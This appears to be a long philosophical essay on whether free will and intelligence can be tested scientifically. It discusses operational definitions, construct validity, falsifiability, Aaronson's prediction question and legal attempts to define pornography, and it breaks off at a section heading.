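# Whether Intelligence and Free Will Can Be Tested Scientifically

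## What it takes for a question to be testable

Roughly, free will is a significant kind of control over one's own actions, and intelligence is the ability to reason, learn and solve problems. Psychologists have tested intelligence since the early twentieth century, while arguing about what their tests measure. It is far more doubtful that anyone could test for free will. Some people hold that the question lies outside science, and a few say the same about intelligence. Others answer that testing doesn't require an agreed definition. People sort pornographic images from innocent ones without one, and a researcher can measure how well their judgments match.

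### Meaning, fact and blame

"Did he act of his own free will?" is hard to test partly because it can be several questions at once. *Free Will Lexicon*, a glossary by Haggard, Mele and colleagues for researchers applying for grants on the subject, explains indirect control with the case of a very drunk driver who hits a pedestrian. The driver may have had little control at the wheel, but earlier in the evening he could have refrained from drinking, and he could reasonably have foreseen what might follow. Evidence bears on whether he could have stayed sober, but whether that earlier control is enough for "free will" depends on what the term means.

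Two people can agree on the word and the facts but still disagree about punishing him, and no experiment can settle that disagreement. Thomas Hobbes, for example, justified blame and punishment partly by their power to deter and reform, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), whereas philosophers who believe in "basic desert" think a wrongdoer deserves blame simply for having done wrong.

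Experiments can help answer questions of fact, but researchers first need at least a provisional answer to the question of meaning, because they cannot look for a free act without some idea of what would count as one. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) separates these questions in a similar way. He sets aside ethics, metaphysics and the use of language, and asks only whether an outside observer could predict what a person will do. Questions about intelligence divide in much the same way. Whether the word covers skill with wooden blocks as well as skill with words is a question of meaning, how well a particular child does at either is a question of fact, and whether her school should teach her separately because of it is a question of value.

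### Operational definitions

The most radical proposal for tying words to facts came from the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman. He created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before. Every existing gauge broke down at such pressures, so he had to find a new way to measure them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009). In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman concluded that a concept is "nothing more than a set of operations". To define length, for example, one describes how to measure it: lay a rod along the object with their ends aligned, mark where the far end of the rod falls, move the rod up to the mark, repeat, and count the rod lengths. An operational definition states the procedure for deciding whether, or how far, a concept applies.

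Bridgman thought a question has no meaning if there is no procedure for answering it. He took an example from the mathematician Clifford, who asked whether everything might change size in the same proportion as the solar system moves through space. Measuring rods would change size too, so no measurement with them could reveal the change, and by Bridgman's standard the question is meaningless. He suspected that many social and philosophical questions would also prove meaningless, and the question of free will is an obvious candidate.

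Surveyors measure large pieces of land by sighting along beams of light, and astronomers estimate the distance of a remote star from its brightness and spectrum, both without laying down a rod. Bridgman accepted that under his proposal these are strictly different concepts, and that physicists may use the one word "length" only because the methods give the same numbers wherever more than one of them applies. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that every new instrument would then bring a new concept of length or temperature, when scientists want a simple and unified account. Donald Gillies objected that if the procedure defines the concept, the procedure can never be wrong. Nobody could ask whether a thermometer reads correctly if temperature just is whatever that thermometer reads. Bridgman himself conceded in 1938 that his famous sentence went too far when people took it out of context.

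Psychologists still adopted the idea enthusiastically, though the objections are more serious in their field. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding. But a rat that has spent those hours running needs food more than one that has slept, so anyone who uses "hunger" to mean the body's need for food will want a definition that distinguishes the two. Hibberd (2019), in *What is Scientific Definition?*, adds the logical objection that if reasoning ability is by definition performance on a reasoning test, the ability cannot also cause the performance. Most people who talk about ability want it to explain something.

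In the 1950s psychologists moved to a looser doctrine, "multiple" or "convergent" operationism. On this view, a researcher uses an operational definition to specify the procedure they are relying on for now, while leaving open whether it is a good one and whether others would work better. This is much more modest than Bridgman's theory of meaning, and it seems to be the only version of operationism with much to offer for a concept as contested as free will.

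### Construct validity

If a concept is more than any one procedure for measuring it, researchers have to check the procedure against something else. For many psychological tests, no authoritative standard exists. A test of anxiety, for example, can only be compared with other imperfect signs of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain how to evaluate a test in that situation. They use the term "construct" for a property, such as anxiety or intelligence, that researchers can't observe directly and infer from several measurements. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure.

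Their model is the thermometer, which shows how a measure can start from rough judgement and later correct it. The notion of temperature began with the fact that some things feel hotter than others. People then noticed that a column of mercury expands roughly in step with the feeling, that different observers read the column alike, and that the readings are more regular than the feeling (samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading, for instance). Later the kinetic theory explained why heat expands mercury. By then people could use the thermometer to correct the sense of touch, which had been the original standard. The first intelligence scale, Alfred Binet's, developed similarly. Psychologists valued it at first because its scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained of his stupidity, a psychologist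 who found no fault in the testing would trust the score and look for an explanation in the child's personality or study habits, or in the teachers' judgement.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate how this checking works with an invented case. Scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition, so the researcher collects more data. Scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, 0.55 with how badly a painful shock disrupts the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. If the test measured ambition, scores should also correlate with social class and career aims, but they hardly do. These near-zero correlations matter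 as much as the others because they rule out ambition as the explanation.

The outcome is a matter of degree, and sometimes a researcher can put bounds on it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose that creativity, by definition, has nothing to do with knowledge, and that a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% (0.40²) of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success on laboratory puzzles that require some creativity, that gives a tentative lower bound of 36% (0.60²). The share due to creativity would then lie between 36% and 84%.

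Testing a construct depends on what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, the set of laws that connect the construct with other constructs and with things people can observe. It also requires that people accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks on others, and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid will convince the first that it is not. Disputes about free will very often involve this kind of disagreement about what the term covers.

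### Falsifiability

A network of laws can also be so flexible that it fits whatever happens. In *Science*, a lecture on how his views developed, the philosopher Popper (1957) argued that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars close to the sun in the sky should look slightly displaced away from it. Arthur Eddington's expedition found this shift during the eclipse of 1919, but its clear absence would have refuted the theory. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, using the examples of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory explained both by feelings of inferiority, which made each man need to prove his daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue.

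A theory of free will can have the same problem. If it counts a habitual choice, a surprising choice, and a refusal to choose all as signs of free will, it rules nothing out, and no experiment can test it.

The criterion has a well-known limit, which the physicist Pierre Duhem described early in the twentieth century. A hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with many other assumptions, such as those about the instruments and the surroundings. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but the experiment doesn't show which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples from astronomy that show how hard the choice can be. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and proposed an eighth planet, which led to the discovery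 of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

Popper knew that a theory's supporters can always rescue it by adding an assumption, and he thought that doing so lowered its scientific standing. But that may depend on whether the added assumption can be tested. When astronomers proposed an extra planet, Neptune, to rescue Newton's theory, they could look for it because its position had been calculated. Cronbach and Meehl have a similar rule for psychologists, that anyone who changes a theory after a failed prediction must test the new version on fresh data.

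Falsifiability is also an easy standard to meet. In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, Norton (2025) points out that the flat-earth theories of the nineteenth century were falsifiable. They put the southern tips of Africa and South America much further apart than a globe allows, which any sailor could check. Norton argues that the strength of the evidence separates good science from bad, and that no quick test can replace weighing it. He is surely right that a theory deserves very little credit for passing Popper's test. The test is still useful as a first filter for claims about free will, since many of them fail it.

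### Determinism and the meanings of "free will"

Most of the philosophical debate about free will concerns determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix every later event. Haggard and colleagues stress that this is stronger than the claim that every event has a cause, because a cause might only make its effect likely. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that it can't. Incompatibilists who believe that people have free will are called libertarians, a term unrelated here to politics. People also disagree about whether determinism is compatible with moral responsibility, the kind that justifies praise and blame, and a person can be a compatibilist about free will but not about moral responsibility, or vice versa.

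The best-known argument for incompatibilism is the Consequence Argument, which Peter van Inwagen put in its standard form. If determinism is true, a person's acts follow from the laws of nature and events before her birth. Neither the laws nor those events are up to her, so her acts are not up to her either.

Compatibilists traditionally say that "she could have done otherwise" means only that she would have done otherwise if she had so chosen, which can be true in a deterministic world. In a counterexample that goes back to Keith Lehrer, Luke's agoraphobia is so severe that he cannot even choose to go outside. It may still be true that he would go if he chose to, so the compatibilist definition counts him as able to go when he plainly is not. Incompatibilists therefore require that a different choice was possible with everything up to the moment of choice held fixed. David Lewis thought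 this demanded too much. He argued that a woman who keeps her hand down may be able to raise it even if some actual law of nature would not have held had she done so, and that this does not credit her with the power to break laws. His critics answer that such a broad notion of ability makes it hard to explain why Luke is unable to go outside. The two sides agree about what Luke will do but disagree about which ability the word "free" requires.

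Haggard and colleagues define free will simply as the ability to act freely, which moves the difficulty on to "free action" and its neighbours. Their entries, together with the philosophical literature, give these main candidates:

- **Uncoerced, informed choice.** A sane person acts intentionally after rational deliberation, and nobody and nothing compels her. Compatibilists count this as enough, even if earlier events made the act inevitable.
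- **Conditional ability.** She would have acted differently if she had chosen to.
- **Open options.** The whole past and the laws of nature leave her at least two things she could do.
- **Being the source.** The act comes from her. Classical compatibilists took this to mean that her own strongest desires caused it. Defenders of "agent causation" mean that she starts the decision directly, through a capacity that does not consist of more basic processes in the mind or brain.
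- **Conscious control.** She can change her behaviour by conscious, deliberate effort. This comes in degrees.
- **Independence of outside causes.** External events do not cause the act, or constrain it relatively little.
- **Whatever responsibility requires.** Some philosophers define free will as the strongest kind of control that moral responsibility demands, whatever that turns out to be.

These differ greatly in how easily they can be tested. Conscious control is the easiest, since a psychologist can ask people to suppress a habit and count how often they succeed. Coercion leaves evidence that courts routinely investigate. Open options are much harder to test, because nobody can rerun the same moment with the same past to see whether the person chooses differently. The evidence has to be indirect, and it comes largely from physics. Agent causation may be even harder to test. Proof that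 the past fixes every choice would refute it, but if choices turned out to be partly unpredictable, an observer would have trouble telling an agent's initiative from chance.

### From a concept to a test

An investigator does not have to settle which meaning is the right one before starting work. The thermometer and Binet's scale suggest a way to proceed, which applies to intelligence and free will alike:

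1. Isolate a part of the concept that observation could settle, and give it a name of its own, so that nobody mistakes it for the whole.
2. Gather judgements of cases. Many people classify the same examples independently, and the researcher works out how often they agree beyond what chance would produce (inter-rater agreement). Where they disagree wildly, there may be no single concept to measure.
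3. Build a measure that gets the clear cases right and gives an answer in the unclear ones.
4. Check it against other measures, against rival explanations and against predictions that could fail. In intelligence research much of this work concerns g, the statistical component that scores on different mental tests share.
5. State in advance what each possible result would show, and about which meaning. A machine that forecast a person's every choice with certainty would be strong evidence against open options. It would leave untouched the claim that she chooses sanely, on good information and without coercion.

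## The claim that free will lies outside science

Aaronson notes that "free will" combines two ideas. A person's choices must be "free", meaning that nothing outside her constrains them, and "willed", meaning that they are her own and not arbitrary or capricious. He thinks scientists can investigate whether her choices are free, if "free" means unpredictable in a strong enough sense. But he thinks the question of whether she wills them is outside science altogether.

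### The sceptic who names another decider

Aaronson gives his reason for this in a couple of sentences. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A choice shows free will only if the chooser wills it herself.
2. Whatever anyone observes, a sceptic can deny that the decision was "really" hers and name another decider, such as God, the universe or a demon impersonating her.
3. Nobody can say, in terms of observable things, what it would mean for this sceptic to be right or wrong.
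4. Science can settle a question only if somebody can say that.
5. So science cannot establish that people will their own choices, or that they have free will.

Aaronson leaves the fourth premise unstated, but it is close to Popper's requirement that some conceivable observation could refute a theory. Even if all the premises are true, they only rule out showing scientifically that people have free will. Scientists might still show that people lack it. Aaronson tends to see unpredictability as necessary for free will, so on his view an experiment could count heavily against free will but never prove it.

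The same sceptic can make this argument about intelligence. Suppose a girl solves a page of algebra problems she has never seen before. The sceptic says that she can't reason and that a demon is feeding her the answers. A psychologist can move her to another room, change the problems, and watch her slow down on the harder ones, but a careful enough demon could produce all of that too. It could also make a man without feelings wince and complain of toothache, or push every falling stone along exactly the path that the law of gravity predicts. If inventing such a rival explanation were enough to put a question outside science, every question would be outside science.

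Aaronson accepts part of this consequence. In *Scott Aaronson on free will*, a discussion of his essay on the forum LessWrong, he writes that neither introspection nor outside observation could show whether a mind that can be copied has any experiences. But he treats intelligence as an empirical matter, so he needs a reason why the sceptic's veto applies to will and not to intelligence. He might say that "intelligent" describes what the girl does, whatever produces it, while "willed by her" is a claim about what produces the choice. But this answer works only if "intelligence" means only good performance, not an ability that explains it.

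Aaronson is also much less patient with a similar sceptic elsewhere in the essay. A religious person might hold that everything is determined because God has an encyclopedia, readable only by God, that lists every future event. No discovery could refute this. Aaronson concludes that this version of determinism is vacuous, not that determinism lies beyond science, and he turns to a version with testable consequences. A demon who leaves no trace deserves the same treatment. Many rival deciders do leave traces, such as a blackmailer or a surgeon with an electrode in the patient's brain. Investigators can look for those traces, and they can also check whether the person chooses differently when her reasons change.

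The demon is a threat only to people who demand a certainty that no science provides. The sceptic who attributes her choice to the universe is harder to dismiss, because he need not believe in any hidden agent. He may agree with everyone else about her brain, her reasons and the absence of a blackmailer, and deny only that a choice counts as hers if its causes go back to before her birth. This is the dispute over the Consequence Argument again, and better instruments won't settle it because it concerns what "hers" means.

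### Other grounds for the claim

Some philosophers divide the work on free will between science and philosophy. Roache, in *Why it matters whether you believe in free will*, accepts that scientists can find out what happens in a brain when someone decides and acts, but denies that they can tell us whether the decision is free. She compares this to teletransportation. Even if physicists understood every step of the process, people would still need philosophy to work out whether the man who walks out of the receiving machine is the man who entered the sending one or only a copy.

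When a reader objected that good science could completely undermine belief in free will, Roache replied that it might, but not without philosophy. This is much weaker than claiming that the question lies outside science. Astronomers needed a definition of "planet" as well as telescopes to decide whether Pluto is one, but that doesn't put Pluto outside astronomy. Roache's own example shows why this comparison may fail. Few people would step into the machine just because a committee had defined "same person" to include copies. Many people similarly think there is a fact about freedom that no definition could create.

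Perhaps each person can find that fact by looking inward, but people who do so report different things. The philosopher Mark Balaguer thinks that when someone picks between evenly matched options, her experience of "just choosing" is some evidence that she is in control, according to Campbell's (2010) *Free Will as an Open Scientific Problem*, a review of Balaguer's book of the same name. A commenter on the physicist Sean Carroll's blog post *Philosophy, Physics, and How It All Fits Together* found the reverse: people don't know why they like broccoli or a certain style of shoe, and their wants reach the conscious mind already formed. Aaronson says he could never refute, to that person's satisfaction, someone who claims to know from introspection that free will does or doesn't exist. He therefore excludes all appeals to inner experience, including his own. That is reasonable, but people who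 disagree about how warm a room feels can still check a thermometer, and excluding introspection doesn't show that free will lacks other kinds of evidence.

Physicists have argued about whether any physical evidence bears on free will. Hossenfelder (2012), in *The Free Will Function*, tried to define free will without metaphysics. She required that an agent's action be neither random nor the inevitable result of information available beforehand, and she constructed a mathematical example to show how both conditions could hold. In it, an agent chooses among ten options, numbered 0 to 9, by reading the digits of a number that nobody else knows and whose decimals go on forever without a repeating pattern. The agent starts at a digit very far along and reads backwards, one digit for each decision. The choices aren't random, because the number fixes every one of them, but no record of past choices,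 however long, allows anyone to work out the next one.

Esposito (2012), in *A Personal Point of View about Scientific Discussions on Free Will*, replied that a skilled scholar could also prove theorems about the gender of angels, by defining "angel" and "gender" mathematically and connecting them to the physical world in some way. The mathematics might be flawless, but it would not be science, because nobody has observed angels. He said there is not enough physical evidence to discuss free will scientifically, but he didn't deny that it exists.

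Esposito is right that a precise definition is not enough. Hossenfelder calls her own examples arbitrary and leaves open how people could find out whether they have this kind of free will. Watching their choices wouldn't settle it, because a random device could also have produced any finite run of digits. But Esposito's complaint is that direct observations of the brain's part in free will do not exist "yet", and a lack of evidence so far doesn't make a question unscientific. Neuroscientists know where decisions happen, so they have a place to look for evidence, which nobody has for angels.

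The philosopher Northcott (2019) makes a more careful case in *Free will is not a testable hypothesis*. He focuses on the incompatibilist's kind of free will, roughly a capacity to influence the world independently of prior physical causes, and argues that decisive evidence about it cannot be obtained in practice. To confirm it, neuroscientists would have to show that nothing earlier in the brain fully determines a conscious decision. Since many things are unexplained, they would have to show that the decision cannot be explained, not just that it hasn't been.

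Scientists sometimes prove that a cause is absent. They can seal a radioactive atom in a box to rule out outside influences, or compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children to show that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism. But nobody can isolate a living brain from its own earlier activity or find a control group of people whose brains have none. Kirsch and Hyland (2017) describe a further obstacle in *Methodological Determinism and the Free Will Hypothesis*: scientists since Newton have implicitly assumed determinism as a working rule. A researcher who follows that rule will respond to an unexplained decision by looking for more causes.

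According to Northcott, refuting free will would be no easier. It would require predicting people's actions perfectly from brain activity that precedes their conscious decisions, because believers can attribute any errors to free will. He doubts this will ever be possible. The best models of neurons and of decision-making are probabilistic, and neuroscience shows no trend towards deterministic ones. The brain may also be chaotic, in which case differences too small to measure would change what it does.

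Northcott thinks that prediction with 90% accuracy would persuade hardly anyone, and that 99% accuracy might persuade people but is almost as hard to achieve as 100%. In his view, whether a dispute is testable depends on the background beliefs of the people having it. In the dispute over free will, each side puts the burden of proof on the other, so weak evidence changes neither side's view.

This lets the most committed people decide what counts as testable. By the same standard, the shape of the earth would become untestable if enough flat-earth believers refused to change their minds, and Northcott does say that there is no absolute fact about whether a dispute is testable. Someone undecided could still learn a good deal if predictions improved from 60% to 90%. Northcott does establish that nobody should expect a single decisive experiment, but he regards the matter as open in the distant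 future.

### Balaguer's open question

Balaguer (2015), in *Determinism and Its Relevance to the Free-Will Question*, thinks that the question of free will, or at least the part about human beings rather than words, is an ordinary empirical problem. He separates what "free will" means from which kinds of freedom people have. One kind, which he names after David Hume, is the ability to act on one's choices and to choose what one wants, and it is obviously compatible with determinism. Another kind is libertarian freedom, which a person has if some of her decisions are both undetermined and under her control, and the indeterminacy helps give her that control. Philosophers can investigate whether people have libertarian freedom without first agreeing that it counts as "free will".

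Critics have long said that libertarian freedom is incoherent. An undetermined event just happens, they argue, so putting one into a decision can only reduce the person's control over it. Balaguer replies with what he calls torn decisions, in which someone has reasons for several options, feels torn about which is best, and decides without resolving the conflict. She might be choosing between eggs and cereal, or deciding by tonight's deadline whether to accept a good job in a bad city.

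Suppose a person is torn between several options, and each of the leading ones has about the same probability at the moment of choice, given the complete state of the world and all the laws of nature. Suppose also that nothing else significantly influences which one she picks. Balaguer argues that she then authors and controls the decision, because she makes it consciously and on purpose, and nothing outside her own reasons and thoughts settles which option she picks. If he is right, whether people have libertarian freedom depends on whether some of their torn decisions are undetermined in this way, which is a question about events in neurons. He finds no good evidence for either answer. A few years later, in *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*, he again concluded that science gives no good reason to deny that people have this kind of freedom.

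If this argument works, Aaronson's division does not hold for torn decisions. A neuroscientist who showed that such a decision was undetermined in the right way would also have shown that the chooser willed it, without observing the willing separately.

The problem of luck makes it doubtful that this works. Van Inwagen imagines God returning the world to exactly the state it was in before a choice and letting it run again. If the choice might come out differently, it seems to be a matter of chance. Campbell adds that making the same choice in all of 100 replays would look like compulsion, while an even split would look like luck. He thinks Balaguer makes a good case that a person controls her undetermined torn decisions as much as she controls the decisions that her reasons determine. But Balaguer needs to show that she has more control than she would if those torn decisions were determined,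 and Campbell doesn't think he has.

Campbell also uses one of Balaguer's examples against him. Brandy can have salmon, mushrooms or beef for dinner, and she prefers the beef so strongly that her preferences determine her order. Balaguer says this is what she should want, since otherwise something might happen against her wishes. Campbell infers that a person can author and control a choice that earlier causes have fixed, and concludes that Balaguer is really a compatibilist.

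None of this affects the claim that some torn decisions may be undetermined, which is the part Balaguer leaves to science. But the practical difficulties Northcott raises do apply to it. Balaguer defines the relevant probabilities relative to the complete state of the world, and nobody can record that state, let alone restore it and count how often each choice is made. The question is empirical, but nobody currently knows how to answer it.

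### Free will as an observable capacity

Compatibilists can avoid most of this objection, because they define free will by capacities that other people can observe. Northcott agrees that their kind of free will is often testable, since it is often easy to see whether someone is deciding under coercion.

Carroll offers a more general criterion by analogy with heat. A physicist can correctly describe a gas either as a swarm of molecules or as a fluid with a pressure and an entropy. Entropy increases with time in an isolated system, so past and future differ in the fluid description, although the laws governing individual molecules do not distinguish them. Similarly, Carroll argues that free will is real if our best large-scale theory of human beings treats them as rational agents who make decisions, even though nothing called free will appears in the fundamental laws of physics. He says he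 will call free will real until someone comes up with a better description of people, so future evidence could in principle change his mind.

One reader of Carroll's post objected that replacing "free will" with "God" throughout would show by the same reasoning that God is real. This seems to miss Carroll's condition. We can predict what a shopper will do if prices rise better from her wants and beliefs than by calculating the paths of her atoms, and the notion of God gives us no similar help in predicting what people do. Another reader asked whether "rational decision-making agents with freedom of action" is what people generally mean by free will, which is much harder to answer. An incompatibilist can accept all of Carroll's theory of human beings and still say that it leaves out the freedom she was asking about. Northcott similarly complains that compatibilists who reply to neuroscience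 simply assume that incompatibilists are wrong about what free will is.

### Explaining why the question arises

In *Dissolving the Question*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that we shouldn't stop at calling the question of free will unscientific, but should also investigate why people ask it. He starts with the old puzzle of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. Two people can argue about this while expecting exactly the same observations. He thinks their argument is empty, but saying so doesn't explain why they were arguing. Similarly, a philosopher may prove that the concept of free will is contradictory, or that it has no testable consequences, and still not know what goes on in the head of someone who believes in it.

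Yudkowsky uses a simple neural network to illustrate what an explanation would look like. Units around the edge represent an object's observable features, and a central unit, linked to all of them, represents its category. The central unit is a useful shortcut for guessing unobserved features. But it can remain unsettled even when every edge unit has a value, and he suggests that this is why a question can feel open after all the facts are known. He asks anyone interested in free will to describe, step by step, the mental process that produces the intuitions behind the debate. An account of how belief in free will helped our ancestors survive doesn't count, because it explains why people might have the belief, not how their brains produce it.

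Asking why people feel that some of their acts are free turns a metaphysical question into a psychological one that can be studied with experiments. A proposed mechanism for this feeling should predict which acts people will feel to be free, and those predictions could turn out to be wrong.

But Yudkowsky's sign of success is that people no longer feel that a question is unanswered. Aaronson excludes this kind of inner report, and Yudkowsky concedes that people can stop feeling this way without having dissolved the question. Explaining a belief also doesn't show that it is false. Neuroscientists know a great deal about how the visual system makes people believe that there is a tree in front of them, and that belief is usually true.

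### Replacement questions

Aaronson sets aside the unanswerable question and works on a replacement question, an answerable one that captures part of what people wanted to know. He cheerfully admits that this is a "bait-and-switch", but says that nearly all definite progress on ancient philosophical problems has come from it.

His model is Alan Turing, who opened a 1950 paper by proposing to consider whether machines can think. A few pages later Turing called that question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He asked instead whether a digital computer could do well in an imitation game, where it tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Turing did not say the two questions were the same. He expected people to disagree about whether the substitution was fair, and thought he had to listen to them.

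Aaronson sets two conditions for a good replacement question:

- It captures some aspect of the original, so that anyone who goes on discussing the original would find the answer hard to ignore.
- It is precise enough that one can see what progress on it would be, such as which experiments to do or which theorems to prove.

Hossenfelder's free will function is perfectly precise as mathematics, but it fails the condition about progress, because it doesn't suggest any experiment.

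An example from physics meets both conditions. When Einstein objected in 1926 to the idea that God plays dice, the question of whether quantum events are truly random seemed metaphysical, since a hidden pattern might always have escaped notice. In the 1960s John Bell found a way to test much of this question, and physicists now often explain his test as a game. Two players, Alice and Bob, cannot communicate. Each receives a random bit, 0 or 1, and answers with a bit. They win if their answers match, unless both received a 1, in which case they win if their answers differ.

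If the players can only agree on a plan in advance, they can win at most 75% of the time, for instance by always answering 0. Quantum mechanics implies that they can win about 85% of the time with a pair of entangled particles, and experiments since the 1980s have confirmed ever more firmly that particles beat the limit for plans made in advance. So the particles cannot have carried the results of all possible measurements from the start, unless they signal to each other faster than light or some cosmic conspiracy coordinates them with the experimenters. Nobody can refute the conspiracy, but Aaronson considers it no better than a God who plants fossils to confuse palaeontologists. He regards physical indeterminism as about as settled as evolution.

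For free will, he proposes asking how accurately an outside observer could predict a person's choices using any technology that the laws of physics allow, without destroying the person. He says it's hard to see what more science could do to show that free will is an illusion if there is no limit to that accuracy, or to support free will if such predictions are impossible for some fundamental reason. Both claims are about what science could contribute, and he expects philosophers to keep arguing about how predictability relates to free will.

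### Whether the replacement misses the point

The biologist Jerry Coyne, in *A computer scientist finds the question of free will uninteresting* (2019), objects that Aaronson has confused prediction with determinism. Coyne cares whether people could have done otherwise, which doesn't depend on whether anyone can build a machine that predicts their behaviour. If they couldn't, he thinks, courts should focus less on retribution and more on deterrence and reform, and people should have more sympathy for those who have been unlucky in life.

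Aaronson answered by email that one can make any theory deterministic by adding hidden variables to it, as Louis de Broglie and David Bohm did with quantum mechanics. He says the question of whether the world is deterministic is therefore about a description of the world, whereas the question of whether someone can predict a person without destroying her is about the world itself. Coyne's wording supports this to some extent. He writes that fundamentally unpredictable quantum events "do not violate physical determinism", so he seems to mean little more by determinism than that the laws of physics always hold. But his argument about punishment may not require more than that. If a thief's actions come entirely from physical causes, Coyne will think retribution pointless whether or not some of those causes involve chance.

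A commenter in the LessWrong discussion raised a broader objection. Aaronson's essay considers the worry that physical unpredictability may not be a kind of free will "worth wanting", in Daniel Dennett's phrase, and his first response is that the truth doesn't depend on what we want. The commenter replied that the number of hairs on a human foot doesn't depend on what we want either, and that if somebody claimed a famous philosophical debate came down to counting those hairs, it would be enough to answer that nobody is interested in the number.

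This decisively answers that one remark of Aaronson's, but it doesn't refute his method, because his own condition that the answer be hard to ignore excludes the hairs. The issue is whether predictability meets that condition. Elsewhere in the discussion, Aaronson answered a milder form of the complaint, that he was confusing matters by associating unpredictability with free will. He said he never equates them, but he thinks unpredictability is relevant to what people want to know about free will, much as intelligent behaviour is relevant to what they want to know about consciousness. He had heard the arguments that there is no connection and disagreed with them.

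Aaronson's essay gives an example to show why. Alice writes down what Bob will do, seals the prediction in an envelope, and lets him open it after he has acted. If she is reliably right, Aaronson expects Bob's idea of himself to change radically, whereas learning how many hairs he has on his feet would not change it that way. A small survey gives some evidence of how many people would react as Aaronson expects. Hossenfelder reports that at a 2011 conference on the foundations of physics, 18 of the 38 people who answered said that a perfect predictor of their choices would undermine human free will. That is slightly less than half, but far too many to treat the possibility of such a predictor as irrelevant.

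The commenter's best argument is about control. Suppose someone is wondering whether to eat a berry and then realises that it is deadly. She should want that realisation to make it certain, or at least 99.99% likely, that she won't eat it. If it were still an open question whether she would eat it, she would have less control over her actions. Anyone who knows her could predict that she won't eat it, and nobody would think her less free for that.

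But if Alice's envelopes were also right every time about her torn decisions, such as whether to have eggs or cereal and whether to take the job in the bad city, it would be much harder for her to keep believing that those choices had been open until she made them.

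## Classifying images as pornographic without an agreed definition

Aaronson avoids arguing over the meaning of "free will" by asking about prediction instead. In the comments on *Quotes and Notes on Scott Aaronson's "The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine"*, a summary of his essay by the LessWrong user shminux, he complained that many people pass over that question "in their rush to argue over the definitions of words". Another approach keeps the term "free will" without first defining it. People have never agreed on how to define pornography, but a researcher can show a hundred people the same pictures, ask which ones are pornographic, and measure how often their answers match. She can then train a computer program on those answers and count its mistakes on new pictures.

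If scientists can classify images as pornographic without an agreed definition, then lacking one doesn't by itself put a concept outside science. Anyone who says free will and intelligence can't be tested because nobody can define them would need a better reason. But the analogy helps only if people agree about which images are pornographic, and it applies to free will only if the two concepts are similar in the relevant way.

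### Stewart's remark and the Miller test

The best-known statement about recognising pornography without defining it is Justice Potter Stewart's, in the 1964 US Supreme Court case *Jacobellis v. Ohio*. Ohio had charged Nico Jacobellis with obscenity for showing Louis Malle's film *Les Amants*, and the Court found that the film was not obscene. Stewart agreed in a short separate opinion. He described the Court's earlier task as "trying to define what may be indefinable", and concluded that the Constitution allows criminal laws in this area to cover only "hard-core pornography". He declined to define that term and thought he might never manage to do so intelligibly. "But I know it when I see it," he added, and he said that this film was not hard-core pornography.

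Stewart did classify a case, and his colleagues could compare his verdict with their own, though people often quote his remark as a joke about vagueness. But he couldn't show that other people who "know it" when they see it know the same thing. Gordon Hawkins and Franklin Zimring raised this worry in a 1988 book on pornography, asking how anyone can tell that such agreement isn't an illusion. We can answer their question if many judges, rather than just one, look at the same material separately.

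In 1973 the Court gave juries more to go on. Under the Supreme Court's *Miller v. California*, a state may regulate a work that meets all of these conditions:

- The average person, applying the standards of the community, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex. (California's statute explained this as a shameful or morbid interest.)
- It shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct.
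- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

A juror who doesn't know what counts as obscene may be just as unsure what counts as "patently offensive" or "serious". To apply the first condition, the juror also has to go back to how ordinary people would react.

Lindgren (1993), in *Defining Pornography*, pointed out that lawyers across the country were debating definitions of pornography, but nobody had taken the basic step of asking people to apply them. He gave law students sex scenes from pornographic fiction and from feminist fiction, which he thought any decent definition should tell apart. The students applied the Miller test and two alternatives. A model statute by Andrea Dworkin and Catharine MacKinnon covers the sexually explicit subordination of women. A definition by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein covers only explicit material that depicts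 women as enjoying or deserving physical abuse and that has both the purpose and the effect of arousing people.

None of the three definitions did well. The Miller test was the vaguest, though it may do somewhat better in court, where it applies to a work as a whole and not to excerpts like those the students read. A passage from Dworkin's own novel *Mercy* counted as pornographic under the Dworkin–MacKinnon statute. Hardly anything did under Sunstein's definition. Only 3% of the students applied it to a piece that Sunstein himself had cited as an easy case, and the feminist scenes ranked as more pornographic than the pornography. Lindgren's results are awkward for anyone who thinks that a definition must come before reliable classification, because the definitions he gave his students did not reliably separate what he regarded as clear cases.

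### Rea's two-part definition

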